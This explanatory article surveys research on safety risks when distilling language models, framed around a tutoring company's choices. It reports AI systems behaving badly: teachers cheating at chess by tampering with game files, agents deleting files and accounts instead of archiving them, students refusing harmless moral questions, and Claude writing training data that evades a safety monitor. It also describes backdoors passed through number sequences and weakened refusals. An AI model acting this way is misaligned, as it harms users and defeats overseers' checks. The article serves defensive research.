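In a typical experiment, researchers tell a teacher model in its system prompt that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They keep only the answers that consist entirely of numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student model on them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) used 10,000 such answers in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, and their student sometimes chose cats when asked for its favourite animal.

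*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes the simplest demonstration, which uses an image classifier. A small network, the teacher, learns to recognise handwritten digits. It also has a few spare outputs that are not trained directly, but they change during training because they depend on the same internal layers. A student network with the same starting weights then learns to copy those spare outputs on random noise alone. The student acquires some of the teacher's ability to recognise digits without training on any digits or labels.

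The shared starting weights are essential to Cloud's theorem. Let θ₀ be the weights that both models start from, and let θ₀ + εΔ be the teacher's weights after it has acquired the trait. Δ is the direction in which the teacher moved, scaled to length 1, and ε is the distance. The student takes a small training step δ to match the teacher on some unrelated text. Following the derivation in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the squared distance between student and teacher changes by

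‖δ‖² − 2ε(δ · Δ).

The student therefore moves closer if δ points even partly in the direction Δ and the step is small enough.

To see why it does, let J record how sensitive each output on that text is to each weight. The teacher's move changed its outputs by about εJΔ. With a squared-error loss, a step of size η to close that gap is δ = ηε × JᵀJΔ, and so

δ · Δ = ηε‖JΔ‖².

Because a square can't be negative, the first step moves the student towards the teacher whatever the text is about, unless the teacher's change has no effect on its outputs on that text.

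For example, suppose the teacher and student both start with two weights at (0, 0), the teacher moves to (0.3, 0.4), and outputs on the unrelated text depend only on the first weight. A student that closes half the gap in the first weight moves to (0.15, 0), and its distance from the teacher falls from 0.50 to 0.43. Its second weight never moves because that weight has no effect on the outputs it learns from.

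The theorem's guarantee covers only the first training step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that later steps might go in a different direction, especially if the teacher has moved far from the shared start. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) reports evidence from the digit experiment that the pull towards the teacher lasts through longer training.

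A student that starts from different weights has a different J, so copying the teacher's outputs doesn't necessarily move it in a related direction. In Cloud's experiments, a preference for owls didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal, which suggests that fine statistical detail carries the trait, rather than a hidden message.

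### Backdoors, weakened refusals and destructive agents

Liking owls is harmless, and a one-line system prompt can produce it. In *Beyond Owls* (October 2026), Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues tested whether more complicated traits could pass from teacher to student in the same way. One was a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Their teacher answered in French whenever a prompt included a female name. Three students trained on its number sequences, which contained no names or French, answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names (ranging from 15% to 39% between students) and on none of the others.

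In another experiment, the teacher cheated at chess by tampering with the game's files. Students trained on 100,000 of its number sequences tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. Students of teachers that didn't cheat tried to in at most 7% of games, so training on number sequences alone doesn't explain the increase.

These results depended heavily on what the student copied. In most of the experiments, it learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens. When Dubiński and colleagues trained the student only on the teacher's text, the backdoor needed 50 times as much data and reached 17% at best. The tutoring company's tutor learns more per example from the teacher's full probabilities, as the earlier pharmacy calculation showed, but it may also pick up more of what the company doesn't want.

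Another study, *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), used number sequences to transmit knowledge related to a benchmark, but failed to transmit a backdoor that triggered refusals. The proposed explanation is that a broad trait slightly alters the teacher's outputs almost everywhere, while a backdoor hardly affects them when the trigger is absent. Dubiński and colleagues chose settings that favour transfer, so their result shows that transfer can happen but gives little evidence of how often it would in a normal product.

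*Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (Konig, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment closer to the tutoring company's situation. The researchers weakened the refusals of two teachers, collected their answers to harmless questions, and trained students on those answers. They then measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model fulfils. For Qwen2.5-7B, the most weakened teacher's rate rose from 4% to 92%. Its student reached 60%, compared with 6% for a student of the normal teacher. The student's increase was therefore (60 − 6) / (92 − 4), or 61%, of the teacher's.

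The other model, Llama-2-7B, was more resistant. The student's rate was only 5% when the teacher's was 45%, and 25% when the teacher's was 94%. The test used only 100 harmful requests and one automated judge, but the gaps at the high end are too large to be chance. The company might create the same problem by fine-tuning a teacher to be more obliging before collecting training data from it.

Agents can also pick up unsafe behavior from filtered data. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher to delete files and accounts rather than archive or suspend them. They then had the teacher plan safe tasks, such as writing reports, and removed every plan that mentioned deletion or anything like it. The student trained on the remaining plans chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous cases, compared with 1.2% for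 the original model.

Some of that increase did not come from the teacher's bias. A student whose teacher had learned reversible actions in the same format still chose destruction 6.9% of the time, seemingly because short training plans taught it to act at once instead of investigating first. Dang and colleagues then ran a more realistic test in which agents could investigate without penalty and their actions took effect. The biased student acted destructively first in 24.9% of episodes, compared with 4.9% for the comparison student. The biased student still usually obeyed explicit instructions not to destroy something.

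The teacher's bias was hard to detect in the data. A language model that audited the filtered plans removed only one of 1,200, and the students trained afterwards were no safer. The biased teacher's remaining plans contained milder actions than the comparison teacher's. A trigger-dependent version of the habit didn't transfer, but its teacher had learned it less thoroughly.

### When the effect disappears

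There is good evidence that subliminal learning is fragile. Nief and colleagues trace the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additions to them. When they updated all the weights instead, the effect vanished. It was also weak when the LoRA additions were very small or very large. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise reports that full fine-tuning failed to pass on a preference in any of three models.

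Dubiński and colleagues, Konig and colleagues, and Dang and colleagues all used LoRA in their experiments, so a company that trains every weight of its student (full fine-tuning) may face much less risk. But the experiments with full fine-tuning tested only simple preferences, and LoRA is popular because it saves money. Cloud's team also found the effect in OpenAI models that they fine-tuned through the company's service, but OpenAI doesn't publish the details of how the service works.

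Choosing a teacher and a student from different model families should help too. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters, then trained students on its answers to unrelated questions. Letter-counting accuracy rose from 27% to as much as 60% in a student with the same base model, but stayed at about 9% in a student from another family. Dang's experiment is less clear. The rate of destructive choices rose by 9 percentage points in a Qwen student taught by a Llama model with a destructive bias. But it also rose by 6 to 15 points in Llama students whose teacher had no such bias, so the Qwen student's increase may not come from the bias.

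Using different families can make the student learn less well, because students often learn better when they start from weights derived from the teacher's. The theorem also applies when students start from such weights.

### Training data that passes a safety screen

Data that looks harmless can also do damage when the teacher has no hidden trait. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude had to write training data that would pass a monitor similar to those the company uses to screen such data. The data also had to make a small research model misaligned, meaning that it behaves badly in ways that go well beyond the examples. Claude could practise against the monitor, and with enough attempts it succeeded.

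The contest favoured the attacker, because someone who sends bad data to a real company probably can't test it against the company's monitor first. Anthropic also describes the monitor as one of several defences. The finding still matters to a distiller, whose training data may come from a model that nobody has fully checked.

Damaging training data can also pass a safety screen when no one has tried to evade it. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compared two ways of teaching models the same false facts, only one of which made them misaligned. Two safety screens checked 400 examples from each dataset and flagged at most 2.25% of any sample, so they failed to distinguish the damaging version from the harmless one. The screens detected harmful content, flagging 76% and 96% of a set of bad medical advice, but the false-fact examples contained none.

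A better screen might predict what the data will do to the model. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) has language models forecast whether a dataset will cause misalignment and identify the rows responsible. It tested this on UltraChat, a collection of conversations that had already passed OpenAI's fine-tuning filter. Removing the identified rows led to less misalignment than the other filters did in three of four models, and tied with one of those filters in the fourth. The result is promising, but the forecaster relies on evidence in the text, and a list of random numbers contains very little.

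### Checks on the teacher, the data and the student

The tutoring company can run checks at each stage. Most of them are cheap compared with training, and they fail in different ways.

| Check | What it can find | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher: origin and base model | A base model shared with the student | Bad habits in a teacher from another family that show openly in its answers |
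| Teacher: harmful requests and ambiguous tasks | Weak refusals, destructive habits | Behaviour that needs a rare trigger |
| Data: keywords and safety classifiers | Openly harmful examples | Harmless text that carries a trait or causes misalignment |
| Data: forecasting its effect | Some damaging rows that ordinary screens pass | Signals with no readable content |
| Student: the same tests as the teacher | Traits that transferred, whatever the route | Rare triggers, and traits that depend on an untested system prompt |
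| Student: relearning and supplied text | Knowledge that is suppressed but still in the weights | What an attacker with more time or better data could recover |

Recording how many rows a filter rejects can help reveal a biased teacher. In Dang's main experiment, the keyword filter rejected between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's plans for routine tasks, but less than 1% of the comparison teachers' plans. A company that saw such a gap should suspect the teacher and not just delete the rows. However, the filter rejected far fewer plans from larger biased teachers, so a low rejection rate doesn't show that a teacher is unbiased.

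Tests of the student should use the system prompt from its training as well as the ones that schools will write. Nief and colleagues trained one student to prefer wolves. The student named wolves 50% of the time with the system prompt from its training but only 13% of the time with no system prompt, so a test without the prompt would have missed most of the effect.

The company also needs to test the exact student it plans to release. Dang and colleagues trained three students in the same way but with different random seeds, and the students made destructive choices at rates of 9%, 38% and 60%. The company can train a second student on answers from an unaltered teacher as a comparison. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) uses a similar comparison for agents, between records with the harmful steps cut out and records that were harmless from the start.

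Rare triggers remain the hardest to find. If a tutor misbehaves on one prompt in 10,000, a test of 1,000 random prompts has less than a 10% chance of catching it. For a 95% chance, the company would need about 30,000 prompts, and they would have to resemble what pupils type.

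## Teaching the student to refuse

Filtering works better on facts than on behaviour, so the tutoring company also has to train the tutor to refuse. The teacher already refuses harmful requests, but distillation may not pass that behaviour on to the tutor. In several experiments, students became less safe during distillation, including one in which they trained only on a well-protected teacher's answers to unsafe prompts.

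### How a refusal gets into the weights

To distil a refusal, the company sends the teacher a harmful request and trains the student to give the teacher's answer. The student mostly has to learn the first few words, because a model that starts with "I can't help" nearly always goes on to refuse, and one that starts with "Sure" usually goes on to comply.

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, measured how early in a response the decision whether to refuse comes. They compared a small Qwen3 model's next-token probabilities on 500 harmful prompts with and without a safety instruction. The KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities peaked within the first 10 tokens and declined after about the 30th. It was especially large on openers such as "Sure" and "Here", and on formatting that starts a title.

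Ordinary fine-tuning weights every token equally. In a 300-token refusal, the first 10 tokens make up about 3% of the loss terms, so the student can lower its loss a lot by learning the style of the other 290. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on safe answers it had written itself, but its token probabilities still differed from those of the same model given safety instructions, including in the early tokens.

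If the training data contains no harmful requests, the loss doesn't measure refusals. Two students that match the teacher perfectly on every chemistry exercise in the data would have equal losses, even if one refused to explain how to build a bomb and the other complied. Whether the student still refuses depends on side effects of the chemistry training, which changes weights that refusals also use.

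Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, distilled students from several teachers' correct answers to science and reasoning questions. The students' attack success rates on two sets of harmful requests did not rank consistently by teacher. This is weak evidence that refusals don't transfer, because the teachers barely differed on those tests. The teachers had been trained to differ in how readily they put people at risk to meet a workplace goal, and the students did pick up that hidden trait.

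### Harmless data that weakens refusals

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, measured the side effects directly. They took three small models that already refused most harmful requests and distilled a larger model from the same family into each one. The data was about 11,400 harmless instructions with written answers. The loss gave equal weight to those answers and to the teacher's probabilities:

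L = ½ × L_CE + ½ × L_KD,

where L_CE is the cross-entropy on the written answer and L_KD is the KL divergence from the teacher.

They formatted the training examples in two ways. One used a chat template, which adds special markers to show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, as in a deployed assistant. The other used only the headings "Instruction" and "Response". They tested every student with the chat template. For each student, the table shows the test on which its attack success rate rose most.

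| Student and test | Before distillation | After, plain format | After, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

On SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, Gemma's rate rose by 35.3 percentage points with the chat template and by 3.1 without it. The problem doesn't seem specific to distillation, since ordinary fine-tuning on the same data with the chat template raised the rate by 37.1 points.

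Budathoki and colleagues say the student's template is the main cause. To test this, they gave the teacher and student different formats in some runs. These are the changes in attack success, in percentage points:

| Student's format | Teacher's format | Gemma, SORRY-Bench | Llama, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | +3.1 | +17.6 |
| Chat | Plain | +2.3 | +1.3 |
| Plain | Chat | +0.9 | −0.7 |
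| Chat | Chat | +35.3 | +27.6 |

The results only weakly support that claim. Using the chat template for the student alone did slightly more damage than using it for the teacher alone, but both effects were tiny. Gemma's large loss appeared only when both models used the template. Llama also lost 17.6 points when neither model used it, so the template can't have caused that loss.

The mixed-format runs are also odd because, when only the student used the chat template, half of its loss was the same ordinary fine-tuning loss that had done so much damage to Gemma when used alone. Perhaps the teacher's plain-format probabilities kept the student from learning much of anything. Budathoki and colleagues don't report how useful the students from the mixed runs were, so this explanation can't be confirmed or ruled out.

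One proposal is to train the student in the plain format and deploy it with the chat template, but this would give up much of the benefit of distilling. The usefulness score measures how closely the students' wording matches reference answers. Training with the chat template raised Gemma's score from 22.4 to 30.2, while training in the plain format raised it only to 23.6. The plain format kept about 16% of the gain for Gemma, 23% for Qwen and 53% for Llama. Using the chat template for half the examples kept most of the gain and did less damage than using it for all of them, but Gemma still fulfilled 38.9% of the SORRY-Bench requests.

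The suggestion is also risky for the school copies, because the company doesn't control how a school's software formats a question. When SORRY-Bench requests arrived without the chat template, the Gemma student trained in the plain format fulfilled 41.0% of them, compared with 19.9% for the original model.

### Copying refusals can backfire

The obvious remedy is to put refusals in the training data. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent about 28,000 unsafe prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and fine-tuned three student models on its answers. They then tested each model on a separate set of 3,150 harmful prompts, also in ten languages. The teacher, o1-mini, gave unsafe answers 3.1% of the time.

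| Student | Before | After all of the teacher's answers | After simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

All three students got worse, Gemma by 16.6 points. Repeated runs confirmed this for Gemma and Qwen but not for Llama, whose change was small. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) wasn't the cause, because Gemma still gave unsafe answers 19.8% of the time when Zhang and colleagues trained all of its weights instead.

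They suspect that the kind of answer matters. A language model classified 57% of o1-mini's answers as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" answers, which engage with a sensitive subject while staying safe. A boundary answer might discuss controversial history or explain why a multiple-choice option is dangerous. A capable teacher can do this safely, but a small student may mostly learn to engage with such prompts.

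Training only on the simple refusals made Llama and Qwen safer than they were at the start, but Gemma still ended up less safe. The change also cut the training set by more than 40%, which could account for some of the difference. It didn't prevent a loss of accuracy in maths, which matters a great deal for a maths tutor. Llama's accuracy on school-level word problems fell from 70% to 63% after training on all the answers, and to 61% after training on only the simple refusals.

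Two of the test languages, Swahili and Javanese, were absent from the training data. Llama became slightly safer in both. Before training, 87% of Qwen's answers to the Swahili prompts were invalid, meaning irrelevant or not a sentence. Training reduced its invalid answers in these languages, but its unsafe answers rose by about as much. Qwen had seemed safe in Swahili largely because it couldn't answer in the language. A test that counts only unsafe answers would miss this, so the company should count invalid ones too.

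### What distilling a reasoning model does to refusals

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and developers often distil this ability into smaller models. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. It scored 2.6 for "adversarial robustness", compared with 56.9 for the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B.

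This score is the percentage of correct answers on AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++, and it doesn't measure refusals. In these two tests, a model classifies text that has been altered to mislead it, for example by deciding whether a review is positive. Most of the questions have two possible answers and the rest have three, so random guessing would score far above 2.6%. Misleading text can push a model below chance, but a score this low suggests that the distilled model often gave no answer the scoring software could use. It may have reached the 2,048-token limit while still reasoning.

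Deniz and colleagues argue instead that R1's students only copied text from the teacher and never had their own text corrected, which made them overconfident and easy to mislead. But another model distilled from R1, built on Qwen3-8B, scored 65.6 on the same measure, so distilling from R1 doesn't always have this effect.

Their other scores do relate to refusals. The distilled Llama's score for handling harmful requests safely fell from 96.6 to 73.4, and its score for resisting jailbreaks fell from 55.4 to 43.9. Both losses are serious but much smaller than the headline figure.

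A student can also become too cautious. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports that a model distilled from a reasoning teacher refused 32% of harmless moral questions, while the ordinary instruction-trained model refused 0.5%. A developer who tested only harmful requests might count such a model as an improvement.

### Distilling the reasons for a refusal

One way to teach refusals more thoroughly is to include the reasoning behind them. OpenAI researchers introduced this approach as deliberative alignment. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, used a version with separate teachers and students:

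1. Collect harmful and harmless prompts, and label each with a safety category.
2. Give a reasoning model the prompt together with the written policy for that category. It reasons about the policy and then answers.
3. Remove the policy from the record, and use a safety classifier to discard bad answers.
4. Fine-tune the student on the prompt, the reasoning and the answer.
5. Optionally, continue with reinforcement learning that rewards safe answers.

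Because the student is never given the policy, it has to learn which rules apply and how to reason about them. The company then doesn't need a long safety policy in every system prompt, where it would slow the tutor down and a school could delete it.

Pathmanathan and Huang tried seven teachers and six students. Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers to the training prompts but didn't reliably produce safer students. Some were poor teachers for particular students, even when the two shared a base model. The company therefore can't choose a teacher based on the teacher's own safety score alone.

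A very small teacher can also damage the student's general abilities. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model supplied the reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter student lost 48–57% of its score on general tests. The student seems to have copied the weaker model's reasoning along with its caution.

Even well-taught students were inconsistent. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt and found that, for many prompts where a single answer had been unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe. The unsafe answers also tended to have internal activity closer to the original student's. Picking the answer whose activity was least like the original student's cut attack success by an average of 28–35% on three tests, but scores on tests of maths and general knowledge fell by roughly 8–11%. The method also requires eight answers to every question, which would be slow on a school laptop.

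### Correcting the student's own answers

In all of these methods, the student learns from text that is already written. On-policy distillation corrects text that the student writes itself. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, use this loss:

L_on = E[ Σ KL(pₗ ‖ qₗ) ].

At each position l in the student's answer to a safety prompt, pₗ is the student's probabilities for the next token and qₗ is the teacher's. The sum runs over the positions in the answer, and E is the average over prompts and answers. To save computing, Shang and colleagues compare only the tokens to which the student gives the highest probabilities. The off-policy version uses the teacher's answers instead and reverses the divergence to KL(qₗ ‖ pₗ).

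Suppose the tutor opens one in ten of its answers to weapons questions with "Sure", and the teacher never does. In the teacher's text, no answer starts this way, so off-policy training never shows the tutor what to do next. On-policy training reaches that point in about 100 of every 1,000 answers. Say the tutor then continues with the harmful answer 90% of the time and backs out 10% of the time, while the teacher would do the reverse. The loss at that position is

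0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) = 1.76,

which is a strong push towards backing out. Reversing the divergence would give the same number in this example. The on-policy loss helps here because it includes a position that the off-policy loss leaves out.

Shang and colleagues looked for this effect in the student's word probabilities. They found places where the original student would have written a harmful word and measured how far training had lowered that word's probability. On-policy training lowered it much more than off-policy training did.

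A student model can sometimes be taught by a copy of itself. Fu and colleagues used a frozen copy of the student as the teacher and gave it extra instructions. These encouraged refusal when a prompt was harmful and a helpful answer when it was harmless. The student didn't see the instructions, so the behaviour had to be trained into its weights. This method would suit the school copies, where the company can't be sure that any system prompt will stay in place.

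The method works only if the instructions make the copy safer. Fu and colleagues therefore measured each instruction's "flip rate", the share of harmful prompts on which it changed an unsafe answer into a safe one. If the model answers 400 of 1,000 harmful prompts unsafely and an instruction makes 250 of those answers safe, its flip rate is 25%. They scored 30 instructions this way. When they trained three models with three of the instructions, a higher flip rate went with a safer student, without more wrong refusals. Across five models, this training balanced safety and reasoning better than fine-tuning on the model's own safe answers or on a larger model's.

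In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) changed even less of the model. They made a teacher by adding a fixed signal to a copy's internal activity, which caused it to refuse every request, even harmless ones. They then trained the student to match this teacher's probabilities for only 50 tokens closely linked to refusing. Training with just 100 harmful prompts cut average attack success on Qwen2.5-7B from 4.6% to 1.5% and hardly changed average ability. The student didn't learn to refuse everything, since judges preferred its answers to a weaker model's on 94% of ordinary requests, compared with 96% before training. On Llama-3-8B, the attack success rate fell only from 3.8% to 3.5%.

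On-policy training doesn't protect against a bad teacher. When Tang and Yen had a harm-accepting teacher score students' answers to ordinary knowledge questions, the students became more willing to accept harm.

### Reusing another model's safety pretraining

Refusal behavior added at the end of training is easy to lose, even when later training has nothing to do with safety. Some developers try to prevent this by building safety into pretraining. The pretraining data for SafeLM-1.7B included moderately unsafe web pages rewritten with safer wording and more context. It also included educational articles and conversations ending in a refusal, both made from the worst pages.

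This is expensive, and in this case it produced a weak model. SafeLM scores 26.6% on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which is little better than guessing. Shang and colleagues asked whether a more capable model could learn SafeLM's durable refusals without losing its own general knowledge.

Their student was SmolLM2-1.7B, which has the same design as the teacher, SafeLM, but ordinary pretraining. They weighted the on-policy loss at 70% and ordinary training on a mix of helpful answers and refusals at 30%. They then measured attack success on four sets of harmful requests before and after fine-tuning each model on grade-school maths problems.

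| Training | Before maths | After maths | Rise, points | Average ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM itself, with ordinary safety training | 0.16% | 0.80% | 0.64 | 27.4% |
| Ordinary safety training only | 2.58% | 14.16% | 11.58 | 48.0% |
| On-policy, ordinary teacher with safety training | 1.78% | 15.82% | 14.04 | 48.1% |
| Off-policy, SafeLM as teacher | 0.31% | 15.47% | 15.16 | 46.5% |
| On-policy, SafeLM as teacher | 0.16% | 5.16% | 5.00 | 48.2% |

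Before the maths training, the off-policy student looked almost as safe as the on-policy one. Afterwards, it was less safe than the model with ordinary safety training. A company that tested its tutor only once, before any updates, could easily choose the wrong method. The third row shows that on-policy training isn't enough by itself. The student needed both a safety-pretrained teacher and corrections to its own text.

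The method also worked on larger students from another family, though less well. These models split text into tokens differently, so Shang and colleagues had to match up stretches of text before comparing probabilities. After the maths training, attack success was 11.6% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama student, compared with 18.7% after ordinary safety training. For an 8-billion-parameter student, the figures were 11.9% and 16.7%. With a cruder way of matching tokens, attack success for the smaller student was 23.6%, worse than without SafeLM.

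The evidence comes from a single safety-pretrained teacher, because few such models exist. The company would also need SafeLM's pretraining prompts and access to its probabilities. The protection is limited too, since the advantage over ordinary safety training vanished when 20% of the later fine-tuning data was harmful.

Shang and colleagues tried the same approach with a teacher that lacked certain knowledge. The teacher was one of the Deep Ignorance models, pretrained without dual-use biology, and the student was a 7-billion-parameter model that already had this knowledge. After distillation and then maths training, the student's score on a biology test rose only from 31.3% to 32.0%. The score of a model that had undergone ordinary unlearning rose from 28.1% to 36.3%.

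That result is little evidence that the student would withstand a determined attacker, because maths problems don't teach biology. The student also kept its old weights, which Lee and colleagues found can make relearning quick. A proper test would be to fine-tune the student on biology.

### A procedure for the tutor

The experiments suggest an order of work for the tutoring company.

Before distilling, the company should record how often the student fulfils harmful requests, how often it refuses harmless ones, and how well it does at maths and science. Without these figures, it can't tell whether distillation damaged the refusals or they were weak from the start. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in attack success from 5% to 8%, the company needs about 1,000 harmful prompts before distillation and a different 1,000 after. Reusing the same prompts usually takes fewer.

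**The choice of method depends on the company's access to the teacher.** If the company can see the teacher's probabilities, on-policy distillation on safety prompts is the best-supported choice, especially for the school copies, which nobody can repair remotely. If it can get only text, it can distil science and maths from that text and then use a copy of the tutor as the tutor's safety teacher, as Fu and colleagues did. It should try more than one teacher on a small scale, because a teacher's size and safety are poor predictors of how safe the student will be.

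The company should mix refusals into the ordinary training, because harmless lessons can wear away refusals the student already has. For text-based training, Zhang's results favour short, plain refusals over careful discussions of dangerous subjects. The data also needs full answers to harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as why some metals react violently with water. The experiments don't establish the best proportions, so the company would have to train a few versions and compare them.

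The company should repeat the measurements after distillation and again after an update. A short round of fine-tuning on new maths exercises is a realistic test, because the company will probably make such updates. Shang's off-policy student passed after distillation but failed after an update. If safety training has lowered the tutor's maths score by several points, as it did for Zhang's students, the company should also know that before release.

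Pupils may write in a language the safety data didn't cover, so the company should count safe, unsafe and invalid answers separately in every language its schools use. Fluent speakers should check a sample of the automated judgements. The company should also test questions with and without the chat template, since the schools' software might use either.

The company can test for wrong refusals with realistic questions that sound dangerous but are safe. Standard tests such as XSTest contain some, and the company can add its own from school science. Suppose pupils ask 100,000 questions a day, and 10 of them are harmful. A tutor that refuses 1% of harmless questions will turn away about 1,000 of them a day to catch at most 10 harmful ones. That may be acceptable if the refused questions are about weapons, where a pupil loses little, but not if they are ordinary chemistry homework.

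## Switches trained into the weights and operated by the deployer

Refusal training gives every copy of the tutor the same way of behaving, but some of the company's requirements call for two. The tutor should give most pupils hints and provide full solutions only when a teacher allows them, and the company might want stricter answers for an account it suspects. A distiller can train both behaviours into the same weights, along with a signal that selects one of them, and the deployer then sends the signal. This serving-time switch needs both parties, because the signal does nothing in a model that wasn't trained on it, and the training is of little use until the serving software selects a behaviour.

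### Tagging text and banning a tag

Conditional training is an early version of this idea. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues used an automatic scorer to rate each sentence of the pretraining text, or each line of code. They put a good tag before each one that passed a threshold and a bad tag before the rest. The model learned to predict the tags along with the text, so it could still learn language and facts from the bad sentences.

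When someone uses the model, the serving software starts the answer with the good tag and stops the model from producing the bad one. According to Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), for abusive text and personal data the software banned both tags after the opening one. For code, it banned only the bad tag, so the model could write a good tag before each new line.

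To ban a token, the software sets its probability to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to 1:

p′(v) = p(v) / (1 − p(banned)).

Suppose the model gives the good tag a probability of 0.60, the bad tag 0.25, and the end of the file 0.15 at the start of a new line. Banning the bad tag leaves a total probability of 0.75, so the good tag rises to 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80 and the end of the file to 0.20.

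The rule applies whatever the user types, which no trained refusal can guarantee. But it bans only a label, and the model can still write bad text after a good tag. Suppose the three probabilities a few lines later are 0.004, 0.995 and 0.001. After the ban, the remaining two are again 0.80 and 0.20, although a bad line was almost certain without the ban. The ban leaves only options that had a combined probability of 1 in 200, and the rescaled numbers don't show this.

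Korbak and colleagues tested the method on models with 124 million parameters. The average toxicity score, the scorer's estimate of the probability that a text is abusive, was 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 with tagging. The tagged models did about as well as ordinary ones on language tests. Filtering out the bad text also worked well, but it reduced general ability more than tagging did on two of the three tasks. Tagging worked better throughout training than only in the last half, with scores for leaking personal data of 0.0013 and 0.0018 respectively.

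The models were still open to attack. In ten rounds of testing, another language model wrote prompts meant to draw out bad text, building on the earlier prompts that had worked best. The tagged models' scores stayed up to ten times lower than the ordinary models' but were still rising after the tenth round. The same scorer labelled the training data and rated the results, so any abuse it couldn't detect would have gone uncounted.

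### Monitoring the banned tag

The probability of the bad tag is useful, but a plain ban discards it. In *How to Control an LLM’s Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, Roger Dearnaley proposes recording it just before the software sets it to zero. In the code example, the deployer would then see a probability of 0.25 at one line and 0.995 at another, and could stop the answer at the second.

Dearnaley also suggests separate tags for different behaviours, such as deceit, anger or sexual content, which each deployer could ban, allow or make less likely. The tutoring company could use tags for hints and full solutions. If a teacher's setting is "hints only", the website's software bans the solution tag, and a pupil can't lift the ban by arguing with the model. A passage tagged as a hint might still reveal the answer.

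Dearnaley acknowledges several weaknesses in the method. Someone has to list the bad behaviours in advance and build a classifier for each. The tags impose sharp boundaries on fuzzy categories, and changing them requires another round of pretraining. The model's own recognition of bad text is also a classifier, and classifiers are hard to protect against deliberate attempts to fool them, so Dearnaley doesn't expect the method to stop a skilled jailbreaker.

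Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) built something similar into SafeLM, the 1.7-billion-parameter model from *Safety Pretraining* that Shang and colleagues later used as a teacher. They inserted a warning tag at about 5% of positions in the unsafe pretraining documents and never in the safe ones. Their serving software tracks several continuations of an answer at once. At each step, it calculates how likely the warning tag is to come next in each one, discards the half where the tag is most likely, and keeps the most likely continuations from the rest.

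Suppose there are four candidates:

| Candidate | Likelihood of the text | Probability that the warning tag comes next |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.25 |

An ordinary search would rank A first. This one discards A and D and ranks B first. But it always discards half, so it keeps some candidates even when all are dangerous and discards good ones when all are safe. It also needs extra computation at every token to look ahead, which would slow down a school laptop.

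Maini and colleagues measured the attack success rate after fine-tuning models on harmless maths problems. With ordinary pretraining data, the rate was 38.8%. Including rewritten web pages, refusals and moral lessons in pretraining lowered it to 20.0%, and adding the warning tags as well lowered it to about 8%. Adding the tags only during later fine-tuning left the rate at about 30%, so a company that starts from someone else's pretrained model probably can't get the full benefit.

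The distiller also needs to know how the deployer will run the model. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens and introduced the tags and rewritten text at different points. The safest models under the search that avoids the warning tag had this material from the beginning, while the safest under ordinary sampling trained on safe text alone for the first 20% or 60% of training. If the deployer uses a different serving method from the one the distiller expected, the distiller may have chosen the wrong schedule, and pretraining is too expensive to repeat. The paper also describes a simpler use of the tag, in which the software stops generation as soon as the model produces the tag and substitutes a stock refusal.

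### Locking a model into one mode

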